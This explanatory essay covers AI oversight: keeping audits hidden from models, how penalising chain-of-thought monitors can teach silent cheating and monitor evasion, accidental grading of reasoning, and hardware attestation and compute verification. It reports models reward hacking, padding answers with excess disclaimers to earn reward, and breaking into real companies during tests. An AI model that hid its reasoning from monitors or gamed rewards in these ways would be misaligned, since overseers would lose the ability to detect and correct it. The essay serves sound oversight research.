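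A private test set also becomes less reliable when developers act on its results. Suppose an audit catches 90% of the dangerous versions of a model, and a developer retrains the model and repeats the audit until a version passes. If retraining never fixes the problem and each audit is an independent attempt, the chance that a dangerous version passes is 10% after one audit, 41% after five and 65% after ten. Even if the model has never seen the test items, the developer has selected a version that the test fails to catch. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping a second private set for a final check and not using it to choose between versions.

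An organisation can also limit knowledge of each audit method to the people who need it. The training team might know that an audit is coming but not which scenarios it contains. This also prevents the trainers from tuning the model to the audit, deliberately or not. The audit team has to keep its plans where no agent can read them, including the agents that help its own members with email and code.

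That makes the audit team slower. It can't use the model it is auditing, which may be the best assistant available, though it can use an older one in an environment whose records never enter training. Colleagues outside the compartment can't catch the team's mistakes, and may spend months building a test that already exists. The essay on closed-door research describes the same problem between companies, where outside researchers have to guess what the laboratories are doing and may neglect an obvious subject because they assume a laboratory has covered it.

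### Secure rooms and locked-down terminals

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that outside experts audit AI models in secure reading rooms like those intelligence agencies use. Visitors hand in their phones and belongings before entering. The room blocks sound and electromagnetic signals, guards protect it, and staff regularly inspect it for devices left behind. Inside, an auditor can have full access to the model but can't easily take anything away.

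A weaker version uses locked-down laptops. They have no USB port, printer or external display connection, and do little except log the auditor in to the company's research system. An auditor can still copy information from the screen by hand, but copying a file as large as a model this way would be very slow. Software can also monitor for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely.

The three authors mainly wanted to prevent people from leaking models or inserting backdoors (hidden ways of controlling a model). In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked, apparently through an employee of a business partner that had a copy. Companies could respond by limiting auditors to sending questions to a model, but the authors think this is too little access for a good audit.

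Hiding audit methods from an AI requires some changes to this design. A locked-down laptop connected to the company's ordinary research system stops the auditor from removing files, but the auditor's notes may end up on a server that agents can search. The room therefore needs its own storage, with no agents on it. If the model has to run in the room, records of those runs shouldn't go into the company's training data. The auditors' conclusions still have to leave the room, so before a report goes onto the company's network, someone must check that it doesn't reproduce the test scenarios.

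Volkov and colleagues identify upkeep and inconvenience as the main drawbacks. They believe that rooms in universities and AI hubs could easily be worth the money, but leave the calculation for later, including whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or to a tenth. An audit that takes three months in an ordinary office would then take just under four months, six months or two and a half years, respectively. If the productivity loss is at the higher end, a developer should reserve the room for writing test scenarios and studying the monitors' weaknesses, and do the rest of its safety research elsewhere.

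### Why punishing bad reasoning can hide it

Secure rooms can't prevent a model from learning about a monitor through its rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader (an ordinary program or another AI model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. If the grader reads the chain of thought and deducts points when the model writes that it is going to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by cheating without writing about it.

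An invented example shows which of these the training would favour. An honest attempt at a hard task has a 40% chance of succeeding and scoring one point. Cheating always scores one point. The model loses one point each time the monitor flags an attempt.

| What the model does | Average score before penalties | How often the monitor flags it | Average score after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.40 | 2% | 0.38 |
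| Cheats and writes about it | 1.00 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.00 | 10% | 0.90 |

With the penalty, the model's best choice is to cheat silently and its worst is to cheat openly. If it switches from open to silent cheating, it still cheats every time, but the monitor flags only 10% of attempts instead of 90%, and the developer may conclude that training has nearly solved the problem.

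A larger penalty can help, within limits. Let *h* be the honest success rate, *d* the share of silent cheating that the monitor flags, *f* the share of honest work that it wrongly flags, and *L* the penalty. Honest work scores better than silent cheating when *h* − *fL* > 1 − *dL*. If *d* is greater than *f*, this means

*L* > (1 − *h*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5 points. If the monitor flags silent cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough. The model may also get better at hiding as training continues, which lowers *d* and raises the penalty needed.

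OpenAI warned in March 2025 that including a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward can teach a model to hide its cheating. Later experiments broadly support the warning. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews several of them and notes that a monitor's score can fall while the behaviour persists. It also cites experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues with monitors that read a model's internal activations. In those experiments, the outcome depended on the detector's strength, the limits on how far training could change the model, and the training pressure. Some combinations produced honest models and others produced models that evaded the detector, so penalising what a monitor detects doesn't always teach a model to evade it.

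The values of *d* that developers measure may also be too optimistic. Developers can conveniently test a monitor by instructing a model to cheat and checking whether the monitor detects it. The same review cites work by Li and colleagues in which monitors trained on examples of instructed cheating could miss cheating that a model had learned through reinforcement learning.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that models can start hiding their reasoning even without a penalty. The researchers trained small open models of about seven billion parameters on programming problems, mathematics and formal proofs. In mathematics and proofs, the chain of thought became less revealing and the monitor less accurate even when the reward depended only on the task. Adding the monitor to the reward made both effects stronger and faster. The models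 learned to cheat more slowly but learned to conceal it at the same time.

The researchers had better results when they rewarded informative reasoning, which they measured by mutual information, here meaning how much the chain of thought reveals about the output once the prompt is known. With this reward, the monitor stayed useful. Cheating never emerged in the mathematics tasks, and it became much rarer in the proofs but did not disappear. The method may not work equally well on the largest models, since a capable model might learn to write reasoning that is informative in general but omits the one thing that matters. Still, the results suggest that a complete ban on rewards that depend on the chain of thought could rule out some useful training methods.

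Rewarding a visible sign of good behaviour can also backfire. During training of Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic found that the model was earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

### Accidental training on the chain of thought

A developer can accidentally train on chains of thought if one faulty setting passes the grader the whole transcript instead of only the answer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI systems, describes Anthropic's errors in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The largest error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and it had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

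An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, but most of the affected samples came near the end of training, when they may have had more influence. The company seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid the practice with the older Opus 4.

Redwood Research estimates that inspecting 100 random examples of what the grader received would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of samples. If the samples were independent, the chance of missing it would be 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. But the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the earlier error. A 95% chance would require checking at least 30,000 samples, so the check would need to be automated.

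One such test takes a finished attempt, changes only the chain of thought and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's random variation, the grader probably has access to the reasoning. A developer can run this test on every environment before training starts and again during training. Redwood Research guesses that setting up a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks, although it describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as wild speculation.

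It also suggests that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this fault. An inspector would have needed to know that hiding the chain of thought from the grader was a goal. Too much compartmentalization can therefore keep people from catching such faults. A company should keep its test scenarios within a small group, but everyone who writes graders has to know that graders shouldn't see the chain of thought.

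Anthropic traced the exposure to several misconfigurations. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the software. Environments must now follow a common specification, with technical protections against exposing the chain of thought. The company also flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults, including tasks that rewarded cheating, and fixed them before using them again. Human reviewers remained a weak point because they dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

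OpenAI discovered that it had made a similar mistake after building a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought. It then investigated whether the affected models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines that investigation. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts in question. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores. OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour also stayed fairly constant.

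The reviewer considers this moderately strong evidence that the accident did little damage, but describes how both measurements could miss a serious problem. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those. The penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million, far too few to show up in the averages. Over a very large training run, the model could still learn to leave that goal out of its reasoning while reasoning openly about everything else. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind.

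A model affected in this way might still reveal a specific harmful plan in its chain of thought, so a live monitor could still be useful. The developer would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals, and later models could pick up the same behavior if they learn from its outputs.

Accidental grading of reasoning may not be the main reason some models write down less of it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's models reveal considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because of training pressure, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main source of that pressure. Rewards for the final answer can also affect the reasoning, because a model may not sharply separate the two. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists other possible causes, including rewards for brevity and new model designs that don't use a written chain of thought. Even a developer that never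 exposes reasoning to a grader therefore has to measure whether the reasoning remains informative.

### Open to the monitor, closed to the grader

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines also recommend live monitoring and storing transcripts in a form nobody can edit.

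NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that OpenAI presented in October. During frontier training runs, an AI reviewer examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn. If something looks suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Unlike these monitors, the software that sets the reward cannot read the agent's reasoning.

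Keeping the two apart is harder than giving them different permissions, because a developer has to respond when the monitor raises an alarm. If an alarm ends an attempt early and the unfinished attempt scores zero, the monitor has become part of the reward. Discarding flagged attempts would still make training favour concealment, though less strongly than penalising them would. In the earlier example, 90% of silent cheating would stay in the training data and earn full marks, compared with 10% of open cheating.

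When a monitor raises an alarm, correcting the task is probably better than scoring the attempt. After seeing signs of cheating in February, Anthropic went back to a version of Mythos Preview that had not yet learned to cheat, losing three days of training, and changed the environments responsible. The monitor's findings then affected the model only through the new tasks, which no longer rewarded cheating. This approach takes much more work, and by that spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

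Some alarms require an immediate stop. If an agent is attacking a real company, the developer should end the attempt even if this teaches the model something about the monitor. Anthropic modified its escape-detecting classifier for training so that it wouldn't encourage evasion, but didn't explain how in its August account. Anthropic could share the principle, which would be useful to other developers, without revealing what the classifier looks for.

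A grader that can't see a model's reasoning can still penalise cheating that leaves other evidence, such as changes to the file containing the tests. OpenAI's guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test environment. But Redwood Research warns that selecting against the cheating developers observe may push a model towards kinds they are less likely to notice. The penalty therefore works best when the grader checks for every way of cheating at the task, which is realistic for a simple programming exercise but much less so for a long research project.

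*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI also measures monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A sudden drop could show that the separation has failed, but a steady score wouldn't rule out the narrow kind of suppression that Redwood Research describes.

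### Whether outsiders can still check

Secrecy about oversight also makes it harder for the public to judge how good it is. In August 2026, the White House said it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, but did not plan to publish the details. The framework asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Critics object, according to a Semafor column, that governments don't approve medicines or test cars in secret, and that a secret process gives people little reason to trust the result.

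The columnist replies that the government doesn't have much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. The columnist sees the framework mainly as a way for the government to learn early what is coming. That knowledge may have strategic value, and the government would want to keep it private anyway. This explains some of the secrecy, but it is a poor reason to hide how the process works. If the tests can't show that a model is safe, the public should know this before a company cites them as reassurance.

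The columnist doesn't mention a weakness in the comparison with medicines and cars, which is that an AI model may be able to read its test questions and change its answers. A drug behaves the same whether or not its trial protocol is public, and a car can't read its crash test, though its maker can design for it. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for AI models, but only for information that would help a model to pass.

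| Information | Would it help a model to look safer than it is? | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and trap scenarios | Yes, directly | The audit team and outside assessors |
| A monitor's exact instructions and known blind spots | Yes | The monitoring team and outside assessors |
| The general method, such as monitoring the chain of thought | Slightly, but models can read about it in published research | Everyone |
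| Total share of activity monitored, error rates and test results | Very little, if the figures don't show where the gaps are | Everyone |
| Which models the rules cover, who decides, and what happens after a failure | Hardly at all | Everyone |

The White House could therefore publish most of its framework without spoiling its tests. Similarly, OpenAI has released datasets and code for measuring monitorability, while some of its tests rely on private or restricted data. Other researchers can examine the method and run the public tests, but they can't confirm every result OpenAI reports.

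In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they estimated that the system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or on models of equal or greater power. This single estimate shows the public that about 6% to 25% of that traffic was out of the system's reach, without revealing to an agent where the gap is.

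Someone independent still has to see what is kept private, or the public has to trust the developer's figures. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of a pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that "never left the premises". They gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what had been removed, so readers couldn't tell how much it mattered.

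Apollo Research has better terms for a later assessment, one of four that OpenAI agreed to in November. It plans to publish two reports, including one on whether OpenAI would detect a model secretly working against it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish findings based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

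Companies withhold much information for reasons other than hiding tests from an AI. Anthropic says it redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. Its internal Stress-Testing Team received the redacted material, but the team's members are Anthropic employees. OpenAI left the scale of its training out of its report on accidental grading because the figure was commercially sensitive, although Redwood Research considered this the most important missing fact. Redwood's reviewer found the report reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI but unconvincing for those who suspect the company of choosing its evidence selectively.

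The essay on closed-door research also suggests less respectable motives for secrecy. A company may want to be known as the only safe laboratory, or may prefer not to publicise a safety method that it finds too expensive to use. A developer that withholds information because its models might read it should therefore be able to explain to an outside assessor how a model could use that information, or else give a different reason for keeping it secret.

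## Verifying a sealed computation without reading its contents

The evaluators who visited OpenAI could read some of the company's private material, but often an outsider can read none. A hospital that rents a cloud machine can't look inside the cloud company's data centre, and a government won't let a rival state read the code and data of its AI laboratories. Both the hospital and the rival may still want proof that the machines are doing what their operator claims.

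Attestation offers some proof before the work begins by identifying the program that will do it. In commit-and-sample verification, which offers some proof afterwards, the operator hands over fingerprints of its records as it works and must later reveal a random selection of those records.

### Attestation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to summarise patient records inside a cloud company's trusted execution environment. Before it sends any records, it needs to know that the machine is running the program it approved, and not an altered copy that saves them. It can find out in four steps:

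1. The hardware measures the code. As the sealed machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that only the chip holds. The signed report includes a random number that the hospital has just sent, so the cloud company can't reuse an old report.
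3. The hospital checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it approved.
4. If everything matches, the hospital releases the records, or the key that decrypts them, over a connection that ends inside the sealed machine. Otherwise it sends nothing.

A large model also needs graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the calculation, so the hospital has to check those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes combining an Intel processor's report on the virtual machine with a report from the NVIDIA GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after the whole chain of signatures has been verified. From then on, the hardware protects the prompts, the answers and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) in memory and on the links between chips.

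A valid report shows which software the machine loaded at launch, but not whether that software works properly. If the approved program has a bug that copies patient records into an error message, the measurement will still match. The report may not identify the AI model, because a server program usually loads the weights after it starts. The hospital knows which model it is using only if the measured program checks the hash of the weights and rejects any that don't match.

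Even then, the hospital can't tell from a hash how the model will behave. The Claude models that broke into real companies during hacking tests were the models the testers meant to run, so they would have passed this check. But if an independent tester publishes a model's hash along with its test results, a customer can use attestation to confirm that a sealed machine is running that exact model. The customer still has to decide whether the test was good.

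Companies also use "attestation" more loosely. RAND's guide applies the term to documents that record the approved use of a model or support an annual review. No hardware backs these documents, so a buyer should ask which kind of attestation a seller is offering.

### Open code around a closed program

An AI company may refuse to show anyone its server code. An auditor who gets only the program's hash can confirm that the program hasn't changed since yesterday, but can't tell what it does with the data.

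With Google's Encrypted Zone, the auditor can instead examine the open code that surrounds the closed program. This code, the enforcer, runs inside the trusted execution environment. The closed program runs in a container, an isolated software package with no network connection of its own, and communicates only through the enforcer. A configuration file, the manifest, lists the permitted paths and the kinds of data they may carry, and the enforcer blocks everything else.

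Each patient record arrives with a label marking it as private to one user. The closed server can read the record, but the enforcer then lets the data leave only if they go, encrypted, directly to the user who owns them or pass through an audited program allowed to remove the label. Such a program might turn a thousand records into one average. Its code must be public because it can override the enforcer's usual rules.

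The hardware needs to measure little besides the enforcer, which checks signed endorsements of the other programs before it starts them. If several machines share the work, each must pass attestation to get the certificate it needs to join, so nobody can add a machine with an altered enforcer.

A mistake in an audited program would probably do the most damage, because one that removes the private label too readily could release the data the enforcer is meant to block.

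Leaks between users are harder to rule out. A closed server that has just handled one patient's record could repeat part of it in its answer to the next patient. Google's *Future directions* explains that the system must rely on audited code for such work or restart the closed program after every request, which slows it down considerably. Google plans a faster method: the enforcer would save a clean copy of the program's memory and restore it after each request.

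### Committing to records and opening a sample

Attestation depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. A hospital may reasonably do so, but the United States and China would find it much harder if they agreed to limit AI development and each wanted to check the other's compliance. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, sets out a design for that situation. Cankaya published it partly to attract criticism, and nobody has built the whole system.

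In this design, a data centre operator must convince an inspector from the other side that it is running only permitted work. It must do so without revealing its models, code or customers' data.

Network taps collect the evidence. They are small devices on the cables that connect each group of AI chips to the rest of the data centre. A tap copies the traffic and hashes it in blocks, using fixed circuits that can't run other software. Deutsche Börse already uses 60 similar devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp the traffic on its exchange network.

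The inspector receives only the hashes, which commit the operator to the underlying data. The operator keeps that data but can't change it later without detection, because altered data wouldn't match the hashes. A splitter in the fibre-optic cable gives the operator an identical copy of whatever the tap sends, so the operator can recompute the hashes and check that the inspector's device isn't secretly sending anything else. The operator also passes the signal through its own equipment to remove any message hidden in the timing or in the light itself.

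Days or months later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must then put the matching data into a secure evaluation environment, a small group of computers inside its own building, air-gapped except for tightly controlled links for challenges and results. The environment contains at least three sets of machines from different supply chains, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party.

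Each set of machines checks the data against the hash. It then reruns the AI model on the same input to see whether it produces the recorded output, and looks for uses that the agreement bans. A result leaves the building only if all the machines agree. If they find nothing wrong, the result only needs to contain the hashes they checked.

The operator fails the test outright if the data are missing or don't match the hash. If the repeated calculation gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the work or something may have broken, so the two sides have to investigate.

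Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya would have the operator record what determines that order: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). Only the batch size changes while a model is in use, so the extra record is small. The machine that repeats the calculation never receives the output that the operator claims, so a compromised machine can't copy the expected answer.

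The search for banned uses is less exact because it depends on what the text means. AI models could do it, but they make mistakes, and a sample could contain instructions meant to mislead them. The commitment lets an inspector examine the same records again a year later with better software, so a cheat would have to anticipate what that software will be able to find.

### How much a sample can find

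The arithmetic is the same as for sampling transcripts of hacking tests, but here the operator may be dishonest, so it must commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspector will open.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a very large record is illicit and the inspector opens *n* random samples. All of them are innocent with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so

probability of finding at least one illicit sample = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

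The formula doesn't include the size of the record, so as long as the record is much larger than the sample, an inspector needs no more samples for a million chips than for a thousand. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*f* samples. The table applies this to Cankaya's example of 200,000 GPUs that handle about 17 billion requests a day.

| Illicit share of the record | Illicit requests per day | Chance of detection with 300 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
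|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 million | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 17 million | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.7 million | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 170,000 | 0.3% | about 300,000 |

Sampling is good at finding large-scale violations. If a state secretly trains a forbidden model and the training makes up 1% of its records, an inspector who opens ten random records a day has a 95% chance of catching it within a month.

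Sampling would, however, almost certainly miss a single conversation in which a model helped somebody design a weapon. To have a 95% chance of opening one particular request out of 17 billion, the inspector would have to open about 16 billion.

A clean audit can also miss many illicit requests, even if they are a tiny share of the total. If an inspector opens about 11,000 samples in a day and finds nothing illicit, the illicit share is below 0.028% at 95% confidence. In Cankaya's example, that could still be almost 5 million requests.

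The fraction *f* is a share of the record, not necessarily of the chips. During training, chips exchange most of their data with one another, and a tap at the edge of the group doesn't capture this traffic. A hidden training run could therefore occupy 1% of the chips and produce far less than 1% of the record. Cankaya suggests placing the taps around larger groups of chips for training, or tapping the much faster links between the chips.

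Cankaya also proposes comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. If the requests in the record account for only half of the chips' capacity, the inspector can ask what the other half was used for. The inspector could also fill a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and demand pieces of that data at short notice. This would interrupt the work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the inspector filled the disks too.

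A chance of detection well below 95% may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya borrows an argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell about parties that want to cheat without getting caught. Such a party will be deterred if the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a state that got caught would lose more than 20 times what it hopes to gain, a 5% chance is enough. For a violation that makes up one record in 100,000, a 5% chance of detection takes about 5,100 samples, while a 95% chance takes about 300,000. The argument is reasonable for governments and large companies, but not for a thief with a stolen access key, who loses little if the victim's data centre fails an audit, or for an AI agent that doesn't consider how discovery would harm its developer.

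Deterrence also fails if a cheater can blame a malfunction. Suppose one in a thousand repeated calculations fails to match the original for innocent reasons. An audit of 11,000 samples would produce about 11 false alarms, while an illicit share of 0.028% would produce about three real ones. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the usual error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate a mismatch, but hasn't worked out the procedure.

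Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the evaluation environment. They let the operator show that a certain model produced a certain output without giving the weights to anyone. The proofs are slow to generate. One system, zkLLM, needs 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass of text through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 108 proofs a day. But 100 of the 200,000 GPUs could supply proofs for the 11,000 daily samples. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need 1,000 GPUs. The remaining obstacle is that these proofs work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions in a particular order, and reproducing that order inside a proof remains unsolved.

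### Technical limits in 2026

The number of chips that attestation can cover is changing quickly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that confidential computing doesn't yet support work across several GPUs, but that claim rests on older sources. The Blackwell benchmark paper describes encrypted links between GPUs in the same system. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack goes further and encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. CRN Asia reported at the launch in January that NVIDIA's partners would offer the rack from the second half of the year (*Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026).

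A rack is still small compared with a large training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 GPUs as a typical number for a leading developer, which would fill about 1,400 such racks. An inspector would have to confirm that every rack is genuine and that the racks are connected as the developer claims. At the CC Summit in June 2026, NVIDIA presented a solution for several machines but still described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

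The owner of the building can also threaten a sealed computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, explains that manufacturers have made trusted execution environments faster by sacrificing resistance to physical attack. A cloud company can't read the sealed memory with ordinary software, but it can open the machine and attach equipment to it. RAND's guide repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that such hardware is tamper-proof against physical access. The survey is more believable because it describes a deliberate choice by the manufacturers, and Vaultody is not a neutral tester. A hospital that relies on attestation should also ask who can enter the data centre.

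An attacker may learn secrets without opening a machine by measuring side channels, which are unintended signals such as power use or the time a calculation takes. Ansari cites a series of successful attacks on Intel's SGX, an earlier kind of trusted execution environment, as a warning. Also, if researchers break a cryptographic method built into the chip, the owner has to replace the hardware.

Side channels pose a risk to both the operator and the inspector in Cankaya's design. The operator could use radio signals or power lines to send results past the taps. Cankaya thinks such hidden traffic can realistically be kept below a few thousand bits per second, but not eliminated. In the evaluation environment, where the inspector's own machines handle the operator's secrets, even a few leaked bits could matter. One of those machines could be rigged to leak a bit by failing, so the two sides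 would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Cankaya has given up on chips that both sides can trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect. Arms-control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers would both accept, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The parts of Cankaya's design that both sides must inspect are therefore mostly optical, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres. Guards, cameras and surprise inspections have to protect the rest of the design.

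Slower performance seems to be the least serious limitation of confidential computing. The survey reports a slowdown of under 7% for answering requests with an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model probably does more calculation for each piece of data that crosses the encrypted link between processor and GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which this link was also an important source of delay, and others in which unprotected machines switched between models faster. The slowdown should be small for a service that keeps one large model running, but may be greater for one that constantly loads different small models.

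Besides losing speed, engineers can't diagnose a crash the usual way, by looking at the request that caused it. In Google's Encrypted Zone, a closed program can report only measurements whose names and attributes are on an approved list. The restriction is sensible because a malicious program could otherwise hide a patient's name in what looks like an error code. But the list will include the right measurement for a fault only if someone foresaw that fault.

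Google hopes to loosen the restriction with differential privacy, which adds random noise to totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data are included. Engineers would get more varied statistics but still could not see the request that failed. People investigating misuse inside the sealed machine cannot see individual requests either.

### Monitoring built into the hardware

Some researchers would rather have the chips or the data centre produce the evidence. Ansari compares 20 mechanisms for doing this and rates how close each is to practical use. The table shows five of them.

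| Method | What an inspector can learn | Main weakness | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Covers only rented computers | Deployable now |
| Measuring a site's power use | Whether the site is running a very large computation | Can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation | Deployable now for rough detection |
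| Visits by inspectors | What hardware is on site | Needs many staff and isn't continuous | Deployable now |
| Counters on chips | How much calculation each chip has done | Existing counters don't resist tampering | Needs research |
| Saved stages of a training run, which an inspector can replay | Whether the run followed the process the developer claims | No secure and efficient method yet | Needs research |

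Software can also guess from power, memory and network use whether a machine is training an AI model. Classifiers have done this with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model when users weren't trying to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically tested them on disguised work.

The most ambitious proposal puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. This processor would monitor every instruction and could confirm how much calculation a developer had done, or which data it had used, without revealing the model. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip counting and enforcement, and another four years to get the new chips into wide use. These methods are therefore the furthest from being ready, although they are the ones most needed for a treaty between rival states.

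O'Gara and colleagues warn that such hardware, if carelessly designed, could also give governments a new means of surveillance. But doing without private verification might not protect privacy either. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that states that don't trust chip monitoring may insist on seeing everything the chips run, or may have to switch the chips off. A developer that wants to keep its secrets under a future treaty therefore has reason to help make private verification work.

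### Whether a government can demand access

A government could order the cloud company to let it read the work instead of relying on samples. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The Trump administration later revoked the executive order behind the proposal. No court has settled how the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, applies to encrypted data in the cloud, so legal arguments about it rely on older cases about phones, email and online storage.

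The Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A cloud company is therefore free to search its customers' files for its own purposes, but if it searches mainly to help the government, it may count as the government's agent. US law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they discover, and several appeals courts have held that this doesn't make them government agents, because the law doesn't require them to look for it. Lu concludes that a rule requiring cloud companies to report dangerous training they already know about would probably be constitutional, but one requiring them to inspect training data might not be.

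The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encryption to a locked container, which courts have protected. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like a foreign language, and courts have never treated translation as a search. Lu replies that an investigator can learn a language but can't guess a good encryption key. She also points out that the Supreme Court has since strongly protected the contents and location records of mobile phones. Those decisions depended heavily on how much a phone reveals about its owner's private life, so Lu's argument is probably stronger for a hospital's patient records than for a company's code.

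Records of how much computing a customer bought, when, and how it paid probably have no such protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, and a cloud company needs this information to bill customers. The government could therefore learn that somebody had run a very large training job without learning what it was for.

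A customer might also give up protection by accepting the cloud company's terms of service. In *United States v. Bohannon*, a court held that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his online folders by agreeing to its terms. In *United States v. Warshak*, another court held that an internet provider's right to look at emails didn't end the customer's expectation of privacy. Lu thinks the terms of the three largest cloud companies probably don't count as consent, because they leave customers in control of their data and don't mention searches on behalf of law enforcement.

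Federal appeals courts also disagree about automated alerts. When software flags a file and no employee at the company opens it, two courts have held that the government goes beyond the company's search by opening the file itself, and two have held that it doesn't. This could matter for AI monitoring when the developer receives an alert but never reads the conversation, as with customer-held records. Officials may need a warrant to read that conversation in some parts of the country but not in others.

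A warrant doesn't help if the cloud company has no key, so the government might want to force companies to build a means of access, or backdoor. In 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass the security of an attacker's iPhone, but got into the phone another way before the courts had fully resolved the dispute. Lu argues that such an order would violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, since some courts treat computer code as expression and the companies' encryption reflects their public commitment to privacy. Her critics reply that purely functional code isn't speech. Lu's speech argument seems weaker than the one about searches, because a company could say that almost any feature it advertises expresses its values.

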